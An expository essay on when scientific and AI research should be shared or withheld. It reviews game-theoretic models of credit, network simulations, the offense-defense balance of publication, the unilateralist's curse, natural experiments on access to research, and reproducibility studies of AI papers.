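In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2017) considers research programmes racing towards the same goal, such as the structure of DNA. They would probably reach it sooner if they shared information, but the priority rule discourages this. Strevens uses mathematical models of discovery to argue that a rule requiring everyone to share could be fair and benefit all the programmes, so every scientist would be willing to sign a contract to follow it. In his model, a project may fail altogether, and sharing makes it more likely that somebody succeeds,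 so there is more credit to divide.

The programmes need the contract because they face a prisoner's dilemma. They do better if everyone shares than if nobody does, but each is tempted to keep its own work secret. A programme would also have less reason to sign if it expected sharing to help its rivals much more than itself.

In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) argues that scientists often need no contract to share their results, because they can often publish a large discovery in parts and claim credit for each. In his Intermediate Results Game, two or more scientists work through the same stages in the same order. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish it, which earns its credit but lets everyone else move on to the next. She can also hide it and start the next stage alone, hoping to claim credit for several stages later.

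The time a scientist needs for a stage is random. The chance that she is still working on it after time t is e^(−λt), where λ is her speed, so her average time is 1/λ. Heesen supports this assumption with studies of how often scientists publish and inventors obtain patents. It also simplifies the calculations, because a scientist's chance of finishing next is her speed divided by the sum of everyone's speeds.

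Suppose two equally fast scientists are racing to complete two equally hard stages of a project, each worth 16 units of credit. One has just finished the first stage, and her rival publishes whatever he finishes. If she publishes, she gets 16 units and an even chance of the other 16, so she expects 24. If she hides the result, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, and then she gets all 32. Otherwise he publishes the first stage and takes its credit, and she expects only 8 from the second. She therefore expects 20 units from hiding, which is less than the 24 from publishing, so she should publish.

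In one of Heesen's examples, the second stage is three times as quick as the first but earns the same credit. Publishing the first stage is still worth 24 units, but a scientist who hides it now has a three-in-four chance of finishing the project before her rival catches up. Hiding is worth 26, so both scientists hide. Over the whole project, each expects 16 units, the same as if both had shared, but their secrecy delays the discovery.

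The general condition for sharing is that credit per unit of expected work never rises from one stage to a later one. Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2014 that immediate publication by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no scientist could gain by changing strategy alone. Heesen proved in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017) that when the condition holds, this is the only equilibrium and anyone who deviates from it loses expected credit. Even if scientists only try another strategy occasionally and keep it when it earns more credit, they eventually share nearly all the time.

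A leading scientist may still prefer that everyone hide their work. In another of Heesen's examples, one scientist works three times as fast as the other and expects 27 of the 32 units if both hide their work, but 24 if both share. The slower scientist does better by sharing, whether or not the leader shares, and once the slower one shares, the leader does better by sharing too.

The condition fails when most of the reward comes at the end, as it may for a company that earns money only from a finished product. It can also fail in academic science, where researchers tend to get credit more for a result's social value than for its difficulty. Schawlow and Townes published the theory of the laser before building one, and seem to have lost the race to a working laser partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

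The priority rule is also harsher in the model than in at least one real field. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2020) found that the winners of races in structural biology got more of the attention, but not all of it. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that the 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed they had a 27% chance of losing a race to a competitor, when the real figure was 3%. They also overestimated the resulting loss of citations nearly threefold. Since people act on the rewards they expect, the harsh rule may describe scientists' decisions more accurately than the rewards they receive.

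Heesen's model covers results and papers, because those are what journals publish and colleagues credit. Strevens objected that raw data and details of method would stay hidden under such a system. Heesen replied that scientists share far less of the material that is too small or too detailed to publish, so there may be no general norm of sharing it to explain. He suggests that fields that want people to share data or code give credit for it.

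The two accounts also imply that different people will complain when a scientist withholds a result. If sharing rests on a contract, her direct competitors should object most, because she has cheated them. In Heesen's game, her competitors benefit from her secrecy, and people on neighbouring projects who wanted to use the result lose out. Heesen proposed a useful test, looking at who complains loudest, but did not carry it out.

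Neither account includes research that could do harm. But Heesen's suggests that a scientist who withholds a dangerous partial result gives up credit, which a less careful rival may collect. Appeals to conscience may therefore achieve less than a rule that binds all competitors, or a way to give credit for withheld results.

### When less communication helps

Researchers might also share too much even when nobody intends harm. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one they understand well. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment that seems better to them, so only two test the new one.

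Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. In Zollman's example the chance of this is 16%. If all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone then works on the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so nobody finds the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only about her own test, her estimate would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have tested the new treatment again.

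Zollman simulated larger groups with a model from the economists Bala and Goyal. In some groups everyone saw all the results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers and again found that networks with fewer links were slower and more reliable. When information travels slowly, a run of bad luck discourages a few people instead of the whole field, and the others keep testing.

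The effect depends heavily on the values used in the simulations. Zollman's old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was less than 2% when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. In groups of 100 with Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

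Less communication helped only when the group was small, each batch of data was small and the treatments were nearly equal. Researchers most need more data in these cases, so ignoring a colleague's results seems a strange remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some researchers keep exploring an unpopular option, or to require more evidence before anyone abandons it. Either way, the group keeps testing both treatments and everyone can still use all the data.

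Other work also suggests that variety matters more than withholding. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many mechanisms, including sparse networks and individual reluctance to change course, improve a group's answers by temporarily preserving different solutions. Too much variety also causes problems. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs could keep a group from settling too early, but that with both together the group never agreed. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that such mechanisms can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

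Different assumptions can even reverse the result. Rosenstock and colleagues describe related models in which well-connected groups do better, either because their members often try the option they currently think worse, or because some participants are biased and trying to sway the rest. Angere and Olsson (2016) add that communication is essential when groups work on different parts of a question and have to combine their answers. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite two experiments with human subjects that found something similar to Zollman's effect, which is some evidence for it outside simulations. They conclude that the effect is less worrying than Zollman's original results suggested, and that seems right.

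The agents in these networks share only results. They don't read papers, inspect code or criticise methods, so we can't use the models to estimate the value of critique. The models also don't represent a secretive laboratory, because even in a sparse network every agent shares with its neighbours. At most, they support waiting before publicising weak early evidence, in case it is wrong. They give no reason to withhold weights or code for fear of misuse.

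### When disclosure helps defenders

A publication can help some people commit fraud and others prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that determine which effect is larger. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the general benefits of publishing, so a release that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worthwhile overall.

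Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

For a release to help attackers, they must also be able to use what they learn. Some don't read research or wouldn't understand it. Others may find everything they need in the release, or may still need money, equipment and further expertise. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since knowing how a detector works makes it easier to evade.

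The people who gain most from a publication are therefore capable enough to use it but not capable enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs between components:

- A new scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves.
- Code matters most to less capable users, because experts could often reconstruct it from the paper.
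- Weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model.

After a laboratory has published its method, withholding the weights may do little to stop a well-funded government agency, but it could still stop a criminal with a small budget.

The same questions about prior knowledge and ability apply to defenders. A warning is redundant if they already know about the danger or if the misuse is obvious. Otherwise, its value depends on whether a solution exists and how many more people start working on one. Some weaknesses can't be removed without rebuilding the system, and some attacks overwhelm any defence. For example, a uranium centrifuge design doesn't help people build better bomb shelters.

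An effective solution must also reach the people who need it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. He wrote that no simple measure would fully prevent this, short of replacing the master-key system. Building owners would have had to change their locks one site at a time.

Software flaws are unusually well suited to disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users may receive it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch, publishing the flaw will often help defenders more than attackers. Both sides of the debate over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field, while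 critics drew on the field to argue for faster and fuller release.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison holds for AI, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software patch can change that habit. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a company would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms.

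Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. In tests of Grover, a program that writes false news articles, the articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless researchers retrained the detector on many of them. And the defenders who most need an insight may already have it, since large online platforms employ many AI researchers.

On these grounds, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They had no measurements of how often this happens, and many of their AI examples involved generated text and speech. AI research differs less from software flaws when the misuse is hacking, because defenders can patch the code that the AI attacks if they are fast enough. Still, the framework is more useful for choosing what to release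 than the models of scientific credit or networks, because a laboratory can apply it separately to an insight, a program and a set of weights.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful judgements about danger can lead to too many releases when several groups decide independently. Suppose five groups have each built the same harmful system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one group releases the system is about 41%.

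This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic group decides for everyone because any group can release the system alone. The chance of a release grows with the number of groups and reaches about 65% with ten. With five groups, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 2% to bring the chance down to 10%.

The calculation assumes that the groups err independently. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be closer to 10%. Competition would raise the chance of a release if groups became more willing to call a system safe because they feared losing a race.

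If the groups decided together and released the system only when at least three of the five judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1%. Giving every group a veto would lower that chance much further, but it would also block more safe releases. If each group had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, at least one would veto a safe release about 41% of the time. A majority rule looks better unless a mistaken release would be far worse than a mistaken delay. That may be true of weights, since nobody can recall the copies, but is less likely for a routine data set.

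Groups can improve their decisions by comparing risk assessments in private, without sharing the dangerous component. A group that learns that four others consider the release dangerous has good reason to doubt its own judgement, so this kind of openness helps researchers to be cautious.

The curse also helps explain why Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what the whole field should do. If all five groups publish because each thinks another will publish anyway, the prediction comes true because they all believed it. But if a group has no influence over the others and knows that one of them will publish next month regardless, withholding its own work delays publication by only a month, and it should not count the harm as prevented.

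### A test for withholding one component

A researcher can apply these considerations to a single component by comparing two worlds that differ only in whether that component is public. Call the component c and everything else that is public P. Let H be the expected harm and V the expected value of what people can do with the public material. The researcher should withhold c if

H(P and c) − H(P) > V(P and c) − V(P).

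The left side is the harm avoided by withholding the component, and the right side is the value lost across all four purposes of sharing. If the component is perfectly separable, withholding it loses only the value it would have provided itself.

Suppose a laboratory has published a paper about a model and is deciding whether to release the weights. Withholding them would lose 15 units of value but reduce expected harm by 40 units, from 60 to 20, so the laboratory should withhold them. If outsiders can use the paper to rebuild the model, however, withholding the weights reduces expected harm only from 60 to 55. The laboratory would lose 15 units of value to avoid only 5 units of harm, so it should release them.

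| Invented case | Harm if weights are public | Harm if withheld | Harm avoided | Value lost | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rebuild the model | 60 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Nobody can rebuild it, but vetted critics get access | 60 | 22 | 38 | 9 | 29 |
| Attackers can rebuild it, but honest users can't | 60 | 55 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Attackers and honest users can both rebuild it | 60 | 55 | 5 | about 2 | about 3 |

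Whether to withhold a model that outsiders can rebuild depends on who can rebuild it. Withholding the weights still loses 15 units of value only if attackers can rebuild the model and honest users can't, perhaps because the attackers are rich and the honest users are students. If rebuilding restored the same share of the lost value as of the avoided harm, the loss would fall from 15 units to about 2, and withholding would still be slightly better. People who argue that secrecy is futile because anyone can rebuild a model should also count what honest users gain by rebuilding it.

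Withholding stops being worthwhile if attackers are likely enough to rebuild the model. Suppose they do so with probability p, rebuilding brings harm back to 60, and honest users never rebuild it. Withholding then avoids 40 × (1 − p) units of harm, which exceeds the loss of 15 as long as p is below 62.5%. Estimates of p can go out of date quickly, especially now that researchers are measuring how well AI agents rebuild withheld work.

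Managed access does best in the table because it returns some of the value to critics while adding little harm. It could do worse with other numbers, for example if a vetted person leaked the weights.

Testing one component at a time can give the wrong answer when either of two components is enough to cause harm. Suppose, in another invented case, that harm is 60 if the code, the weights or both are public, and 20 if neither is. If either is already public, withholding the other avoids no harm. A laboratory that considered them separately would release both, although withholding both would avoid 40 units of harm. It should compare whole packages, including ones that give some components only to approved people.

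The test also requires researchers to measure harm and value in the same units, and people with different values will weigh the two differently. In the basic example, someone who counted the lost value as 45 instead of 15 would release the weights even if nobody could rebuild the model.

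## Natural experiments on gaining and losing access to research

Comparing open research with closed research is a poor way to measure the value of access, because people often decide what to share or restrict according to how important it is. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered thousands of inventions into secrecy. Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that their patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same year and technology. They were cited more because officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret.

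Economists try to avoid this problem with natural experiments, in which an outside event changes access for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. They compare the change in the affected work with the change in similar, unaffected work over the same period. Suppose papers on one kind of laboratory animal went from 10 to 16 a year after a licence fee disappeared, while papers on other animals went from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of dropping the fee is 4 papers a year, because 2 of the extra 6 would probably have appeared anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

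Five natural experiments cover data under licence, research materials, certified deposits, papers and contacts, and the disclosure of inventions. None examined a change in access to code or AI model weights. They mostly measure how much researchers built on earlier work, which is only one purpose of openness.

### Licensed data and laboratory materials

Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private firm, Celera, were both sequencing human DNA. They used different methods, so each reached some genes before the other, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it held intellectual property rights over the data for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene and the data became free to use.

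Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the genes that Celera held with genes that were public from the start. She estimated that Celera's rights reduced later scientific research and product development by 20 to 30%. Theory alone could not have predicted the direction of the effect, because such rights can hinder later research by making people negotiate for access, but can also give an owner a reason to see that others use the technology well (Williams 2010, an earlier version of the paper).

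The main weakness of Williams's study is that Celera's genes may have differed from the others. If the public project tended to reach the most promising genes first, those genes would have attracted more research anyway. Williams found similar effects with several statistical approaches, which makes this explanation less likely. Scientists who avoided a Celera gene may have studied a public gene instead, in which case total research fell by less than 20 to 30%. Williams also compared Celera's genes with a world in which the same data had always been public. If the prospect of profit led to some of the data being produced sooner, the comparison omits that benefit.

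In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied access to living animals. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on the methods for engineering two kinds of mice. Onco mice are prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch genes on inside specific types of cell, as Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues explain in a companion paper. Anyone could read the articles that described these mice, but academics who wanted to work with the mice had to obtain costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. After DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1998 and 1999, researchers only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

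Murray and colleagues counted how often later papers cited articles that had each introduced a particular mouse. They compared these with articles about mice that the agreements did not cover, including "knock-out" mice, in which researchers have turned off individual genes, and mice with spontaneous mutations. Citations to the articles on the newly accessible mice rose significantly. According to Philippe Aghion's lecture slides for the Collège de France, the increase came from authors and institutions that had not cited a given article before, and from papers with new keywords or in new journals. Both basic and applied research grew.

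*Of Mice and Academics* reports no fall in the number of newly engineered mice, though cheaper access could have discouraged people from making them. This is only partly reassuring, because licence income may matter much more to a company deciding whether to develop the next method of making mice than to a university scientist who makes a new mouse. The study's main weakness is that Cre-lox and Onco mice might have become popular faster than other mice even without the agreements. The agreements also changed the price, the paperwork and the duty to report to a company at the same time, so the study can't show which of these had kept researchers away.

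A third study considered who holds the materials. Biological resource centres, which MIT News describes as "living libraries", are public collections that keep cells, microbes and other materials and send them to scientists. They also certify what they hold, so a scientist who orders a cell line has good reason to trust the label, whereas a sample from a colleague's freezer may be contaminated or mislabelled.

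Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, tested whether depositing a material in such a centre increases later research, or whether centres merely attract the most important discoveries. They studied materials that moved between institutions for reasons outside the control of the scientists who first described them, and compared the change in later research with that for materials that had not moved. Deposit increased the use of the materials in later research. But a centre makes a material easier to get, vouches for its identity and perhaps advertises it, and the study does not separate these effects. A laboratory that mailed out its own samples on request would only make them easier to get.

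The mice and the deposited materials help show whether forms of sharing can be separated, because the papers were already public. If a paper had been enough for others to build on the work, easier access to the material would have changed little. An engineered mouse, like a model's weights, is hard to remake from a description. The comparison is limited because anyone who has the weights can copy them with almost no effort, and because nobody was worried about criminals obtaining the mice.

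### Journals and foreign colleagues

The First World War cut many scientists off from foreign papers and the people who wrote them. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) measured the disruption partly from the stamps Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies until 1926. No German delegates attended the international mathematics congresses of 1920 and 1924.

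The share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the opposing camp soon fell by about 85% relative to work from their own country. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists mostly did not know about the newer work, rather than refusing to cite it out of hostility.

Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing scientists in fields that had relied more or less on foreign research. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the countries that became the opposing camp, mainly Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6%. If losing access reduced output, biochemists' output should have fallen more. The researchers followed 8,734 university scientists across many fields and countries from 1905 to 1930. They estimated that scientists who had relied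 on the opposing camp's research as much as American biochemists did published 33% fewer papers a year after 1914, compared with those who had relied on it as little as American biologists did.

Access to the best research mattered most, since the estimated loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of foreign papers as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Scientists who lost access also introduced fewer new technical words in their paper titles, and fewer words that later appeared in patents. In a field like American biochemistry, the estimated fall in a scientist's yearly chance of publishing work that earned a Nobel nomination was as large as the whole prewar chance. But that estimate depends on rare events, as the sample contained only 234 nominees.

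The study's main weakness is that war can reduce scientific output in many other ways. Iaria and colleagues tried to rule these out, and their results held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they accounted for combat and deaths in each country. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research had not died at unusually high rates. The results were similar within the United States, where there was no fighting.

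The evidence from one comparison is weaker than the main result. If blocked journals and meetings caused the losses, scientists who had relied on research from enemy countries should have lost more than those who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries, whose journals still arrived fairly promptly. Their estimated loss was about twice as large, but with the top 1% measure, a gap that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time if the true losses were equal. The evidence was stronger with the top 3% measure.

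The study also can't separate the effect of losing papers from the effect of losing contacts, because scientists lost both together. A laboratory that publishes its papers but forbids its staff to talk to outsiders would cause only part of this loss, and the study does not show how much.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

The US secrecy orders most resembled caution in research today, because officials withheld information for fear of how an enemy would use it. From July 1940, the patent office could forbid an inventor to disclose an invention and could suspend the patent application. An inventor who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison, and there was no appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in every 25 applications, for inventions that included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them at once in November 1945. Between 2005 and 2015,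 it received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications.

The mass cancellation let Gross compare long secrecy with short secrecy. An invention submitted in 1940 could stay secret for most of the war, while one submitted in 1945 became public within months. He first compared each group with ordinary patents of the same year and technology, and then compared the two differences. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern.

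In those years patent examiners added most of the citations, so a citation shows that somebody later invented something closely related, not that the later inventor had read the patent. Patents also listed citations only from 1947, so the earliest follow-on inventions are missing. Gross reduced this problem by comparing patents of the same age, and he found similar effects when he traced new technical words through later patents instead of citations.

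Firms also changed what they worked on. Gross estimates that a firm with 60% of its wartime patent applications in a technology ordered into secrecy was about 13.5 percentage points less likely to patent in that technology in the late 1940s than a firm with 10%. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. But large firms would normally find that switch easier, and small firms reacted most, so Gross thinks many firms did less research.

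The main weakness of this evidence on openness is that a secrecy order stopped disclosure but also withheld the patent and could keep a product off the market. Gross searched Du Pont's catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10% of the other terms. By 1949 there was no significant difference. A firm that could neither patent nor sell its invention had good reason to leave the field, even if it had never learned anything from other people's patents.

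### Amount, variety and who did the work

| Study | What changed | What the researchers counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Data under licence | Later research and products for each gene | 20–30% lower under Celera's rights |
| Murray and colleagues | Research materials | Citations to the article introducing each mouse | Higher after the agreements |
| Furman and Stern | Certified deposit | Later research using each material | Higher after deposit |
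| Iaria and colleagues | Papers and contacts | Papers a year by each scientist | 33% lower in a field like American biochemistry |
| Gross | Disclosure of inventions | Chance that a later patent cites the invention | Nearly 15% higher for the shortest secrecy than for the longest |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the components, because the 33% measures a scientist's output after losing access to many papers, while the 20 to 30% measures other people's work on a single gene. A scientist could switch from a restricted gene to another and publish just as much. Comparisons within a study, such as the larger loss from missing the very best foreign papers, are safer.

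In Gross's data, secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations to the patents of firms that did research for the government under contract. These firms could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers. The result is what we would expect if managed access preserves much of the follow-on work. But contractors also had a government customer, which gave them and their suppliers other reasons to keep developing the technology, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

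Access to research affected the variety of later work as well as its amount. The mouse agreements led researchers to explore new topics, which might seem to conflict with Zollman's simulations, in which groups that shared less kept considering more options. The First World War gives a closer comparison because it divided a well-connected community in two. Iaria and colleagues found that the titles of papers from the two camps became less similar, so the separation made research more varied in one sense. Yet the scientists who had relied most on the other side introduced fewer new concepts. Zollman's model predicts that a divided community is less likely to settle on a false theory, but the study does not show whether this happened.

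Whether openness helps newcomers or established researchers seems to depend on what was keeping people out. Costly licences had deterred people who did not already work with the mice, and many of them started when the cost fell. The secrecy orders hurt small firms and firms without a government customer most. In the First World War, by contrast, output fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists of above-median productivity as among the rest, though the more productive scientists also had more output to lose. Someone who values openness because it spreads opportunity should therefore care a lot about fees and paperwork, even where reducing them would change the total amount of research little.

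None of these outcomes measures critique. If restricting access let a false claim go uncorrected for longer, the number of papers or patents might not reflect it, and could even rise as people built on the mistake.

### How long the losses lasted

Delay is a common compromise between publishing and withholding, so it matters whether the losses end when access returns. Gross found that long secrecy reduced citations from patents filed three to four years later, but the gap then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented some follow-on work in those years without permanently stopping inventors from building on the original inventions. The firms' own shift away from the affected technologies lasted longer, until at least 1960. Changing a research programme back is expensive, and a peacetime secrecy law in the early 1950s may also have discouraged firms from returning.

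Celera's rights covered each gene for no more than two years, but Williams found that they had lasting effects. Scientists who had relied on leading research from the opposing camp still had lower relative output in 1930, four years after the boycott ended. A laboratory that withholds something for a year may therefore set others back by more than a year. The losses may be smaller when people know the release date and can plan for it, which the wartime inventors could not do.

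### Whether secrecy kept inventions from view

All five studies measure either a loss from closing access or a gain from opening it. A decision about caution also needs an estimate of the harm that withholding prevented, and there is little evidence on that. Celera and DuPont restricted access for commercial reasons, so there was little misuse to prevent. Iaria and colleagues measured lost science but did not estimate whether the break had any military benefit.

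Gross did test whether the secrecy orders achieved their immediate aim of keeping sensitive technology out of public view. He identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945, and tracked how often they appeared in the full text of non-secret patents and in Google's scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents did not spread more than words from other patents. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. Since the secret inventions were unusually important, people would probably have written about them earlier if they had known of them. Gross concluded that the policy was relatively effective.

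That does not show that the policy kept technology from the enemy. A spy who copied a radar design would leave no trace in Google Books, and German engineers could have invented the same thing independently. Other wartime security rules were also in force, so the patent orders may not explain all of the effect. Gross also left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because they were exempt from the mass cancellation. His estimates therefore exclude the inventions with the strongest case for secrecy.

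Even if concealment were perfect, we would not know how much harm it prevented. Estimating that would require comparing how quickly enemy engineers advanced in technologies that the United States kept secret and in similar ones that it left open. Lost citations are much easier to count than prevented attacks, so the published estimates alone would show large losses from closure and almost no benefits, even if the benefits were real.

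## Tests of what can be checked or rebuilt when parts are withheld

Reproduction tests measure checking directly, which the natural experiments did not. Researchers try to reproduce a published result using whatever its authors released. If they succeed more often with some components than with others, they learn which components checkers need.

In a related 2026 test of rebuilding, researchers gave AI agents (language models that can write and run programs) a description of a tool without its code and measured how well the agents could recreate it. Tests of rebuilding and tests of checking are best considered together, because the worst component to withhold for fear of misuse is one that people need to check the work but not to rebuild it.

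### AI papers with and without code

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that would have required new data or special hardware. Of the other 22, seven had released both code and data, and 15 only data. The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the original authors, because they thought the documentation should be enough.

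The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 with data alone (33%). The gap was wider for full success, which required every experiment the team completed to support the original conclusion. Five of the seven papers with code and data met this standard, compared with one of the 15 with data alone.

Code helps because an article is usually too short to describe every choice its authors made. More than half of the 22 papers described the implementation ambiguously, and a reader can often resolve this by looking at the code. The team did well even when the code was poorly documented, incomplete or of an uncertain version. But it reproduced neither of the two papers whose code came only in compiled form, which a person can run but not readily inspect.

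Poor documentation of the data hindered reproduction more. For five papers, the data set that the team found online didn't match the one in the article. For four, the authors hadn't explained how they divided the data between training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers. A laboratory that posts its data without saying exactly which records it used may therefore give checkers little help.

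These rates are very uncertain because they come from few papers. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and 15% to 58% for papers with data alone. If code made no difference, a gap this large in favour of code would still arise about 3% of the time. The standard for partial success was also generous, since one paper counted even though the team had completed only one of the paper's ten experiments. Authors who share their code may also be more careful in other ways, which would explain some of the gap.

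Earlier studies that Gundersen and colleagues cite don't fit the pattern neatly. Arvan and colleagues had code and data for eight papers on language processing, but reproduced only a quarter of them. Raff reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine learning papers by writing the algorithms himself. His rate may be high because he chose papers close to his own software library and gained practice over several years. It rose to 84% when he contacted the authors, so a conversation can apparently replace released code to some extent. A laboratory that withholds code could still help checkers this way, though it would decide whose questions to answer.

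Running the authors' code is also a limited check, because it will reproduce the published number even if it doesn't implement the method the paper describes. A checker also has to read the code.

### An estimate for the whole field

AI researchers share code far more often than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the 52,328 that reported empirical research, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%, the share using open data sets from 68% to 91%, and the share with both from 11% to 64%.

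Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they didn't reproduce any of the papers. They took the two success rates from the study of 22 papers and applied them to the whole field:

estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with data only)

In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only data, which gives about 64%. In 2014, the shares were 11% and 57%, which gives about 28%. The calculation assumes that each success rate was the same at every conference and in every year, although both rates come from papers published no later than 2016. The 2024 estimate ranges from about 35% to 78% when calculated with the ends of the rates' confidence intervals.

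The formula also counts papers with private data as zero, although Coakley and colleagues could not estimate the reproducibility of those papers. Leaving them out of the total gives estimates of about 42% in 2014 and 70% in 2024. The rise is then 28 percentage points instead of 36, because part of the original increase came from a fall in the use of private data.

The figures for open code come from the language model's search for a link to code in the text of each paper. The model could not tell whether the link worked or whether the code was complete. The study also covers only published papers. From 2018 on, the share of papers with an industry author fell from its peak, and those papers were documented more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work whose code no longer gives them an advantage. The 69% is therefore weak evidence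 about research that companies keep to themselves.

Most of these conferences now ask authors to complete a reproducibility checklist, as NeurIPS first did in 2019. Coakley and colleagues tested whether documentation improved faster after the checklists were introduced. They compared 35 trends, covering seven kinds of documentation at each of five conferences, and found faster improvement in 15, which is no better than chance. The exception was the description of hardware, which improved faster at every conference. Authors had already begun sharing more code before the checklists, so the checklists probably don't explain that change. Some conferences also introduced them when there was less room to improve.

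### Results from the social sciences

The Center for Open Science, an organisation that promotes openness in research, has reported on a much larger project called SCORE. Between 2019 and 2026, the project's 865 collaborators evaluated 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. One part tested whether researchers could repeat the original analysis on the original data.

According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, researchers examining a sample of 600 papers often couldn't begin to reproduce the results, because data were available for only 24% of the papers. They tested 143 papers and reproduced 74% of them at least approximately and 54% precisely. For papers whose authors had shared both data and code, the rates were 91% and 77%. When the researchers had to reconstruct the data set from its original sources,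 the rates were 38% and 11%.

The New York Times (2026) reported that about 9% of the results came out completely different even with the authors' own code. The economist Abel Brodeur, who runs a similar project, told the newspaper that researchers sometimes make mistakes when they format their data or write their programs. Finding such mistakes is a benefit of sharing, because nobody could trace them without the code.

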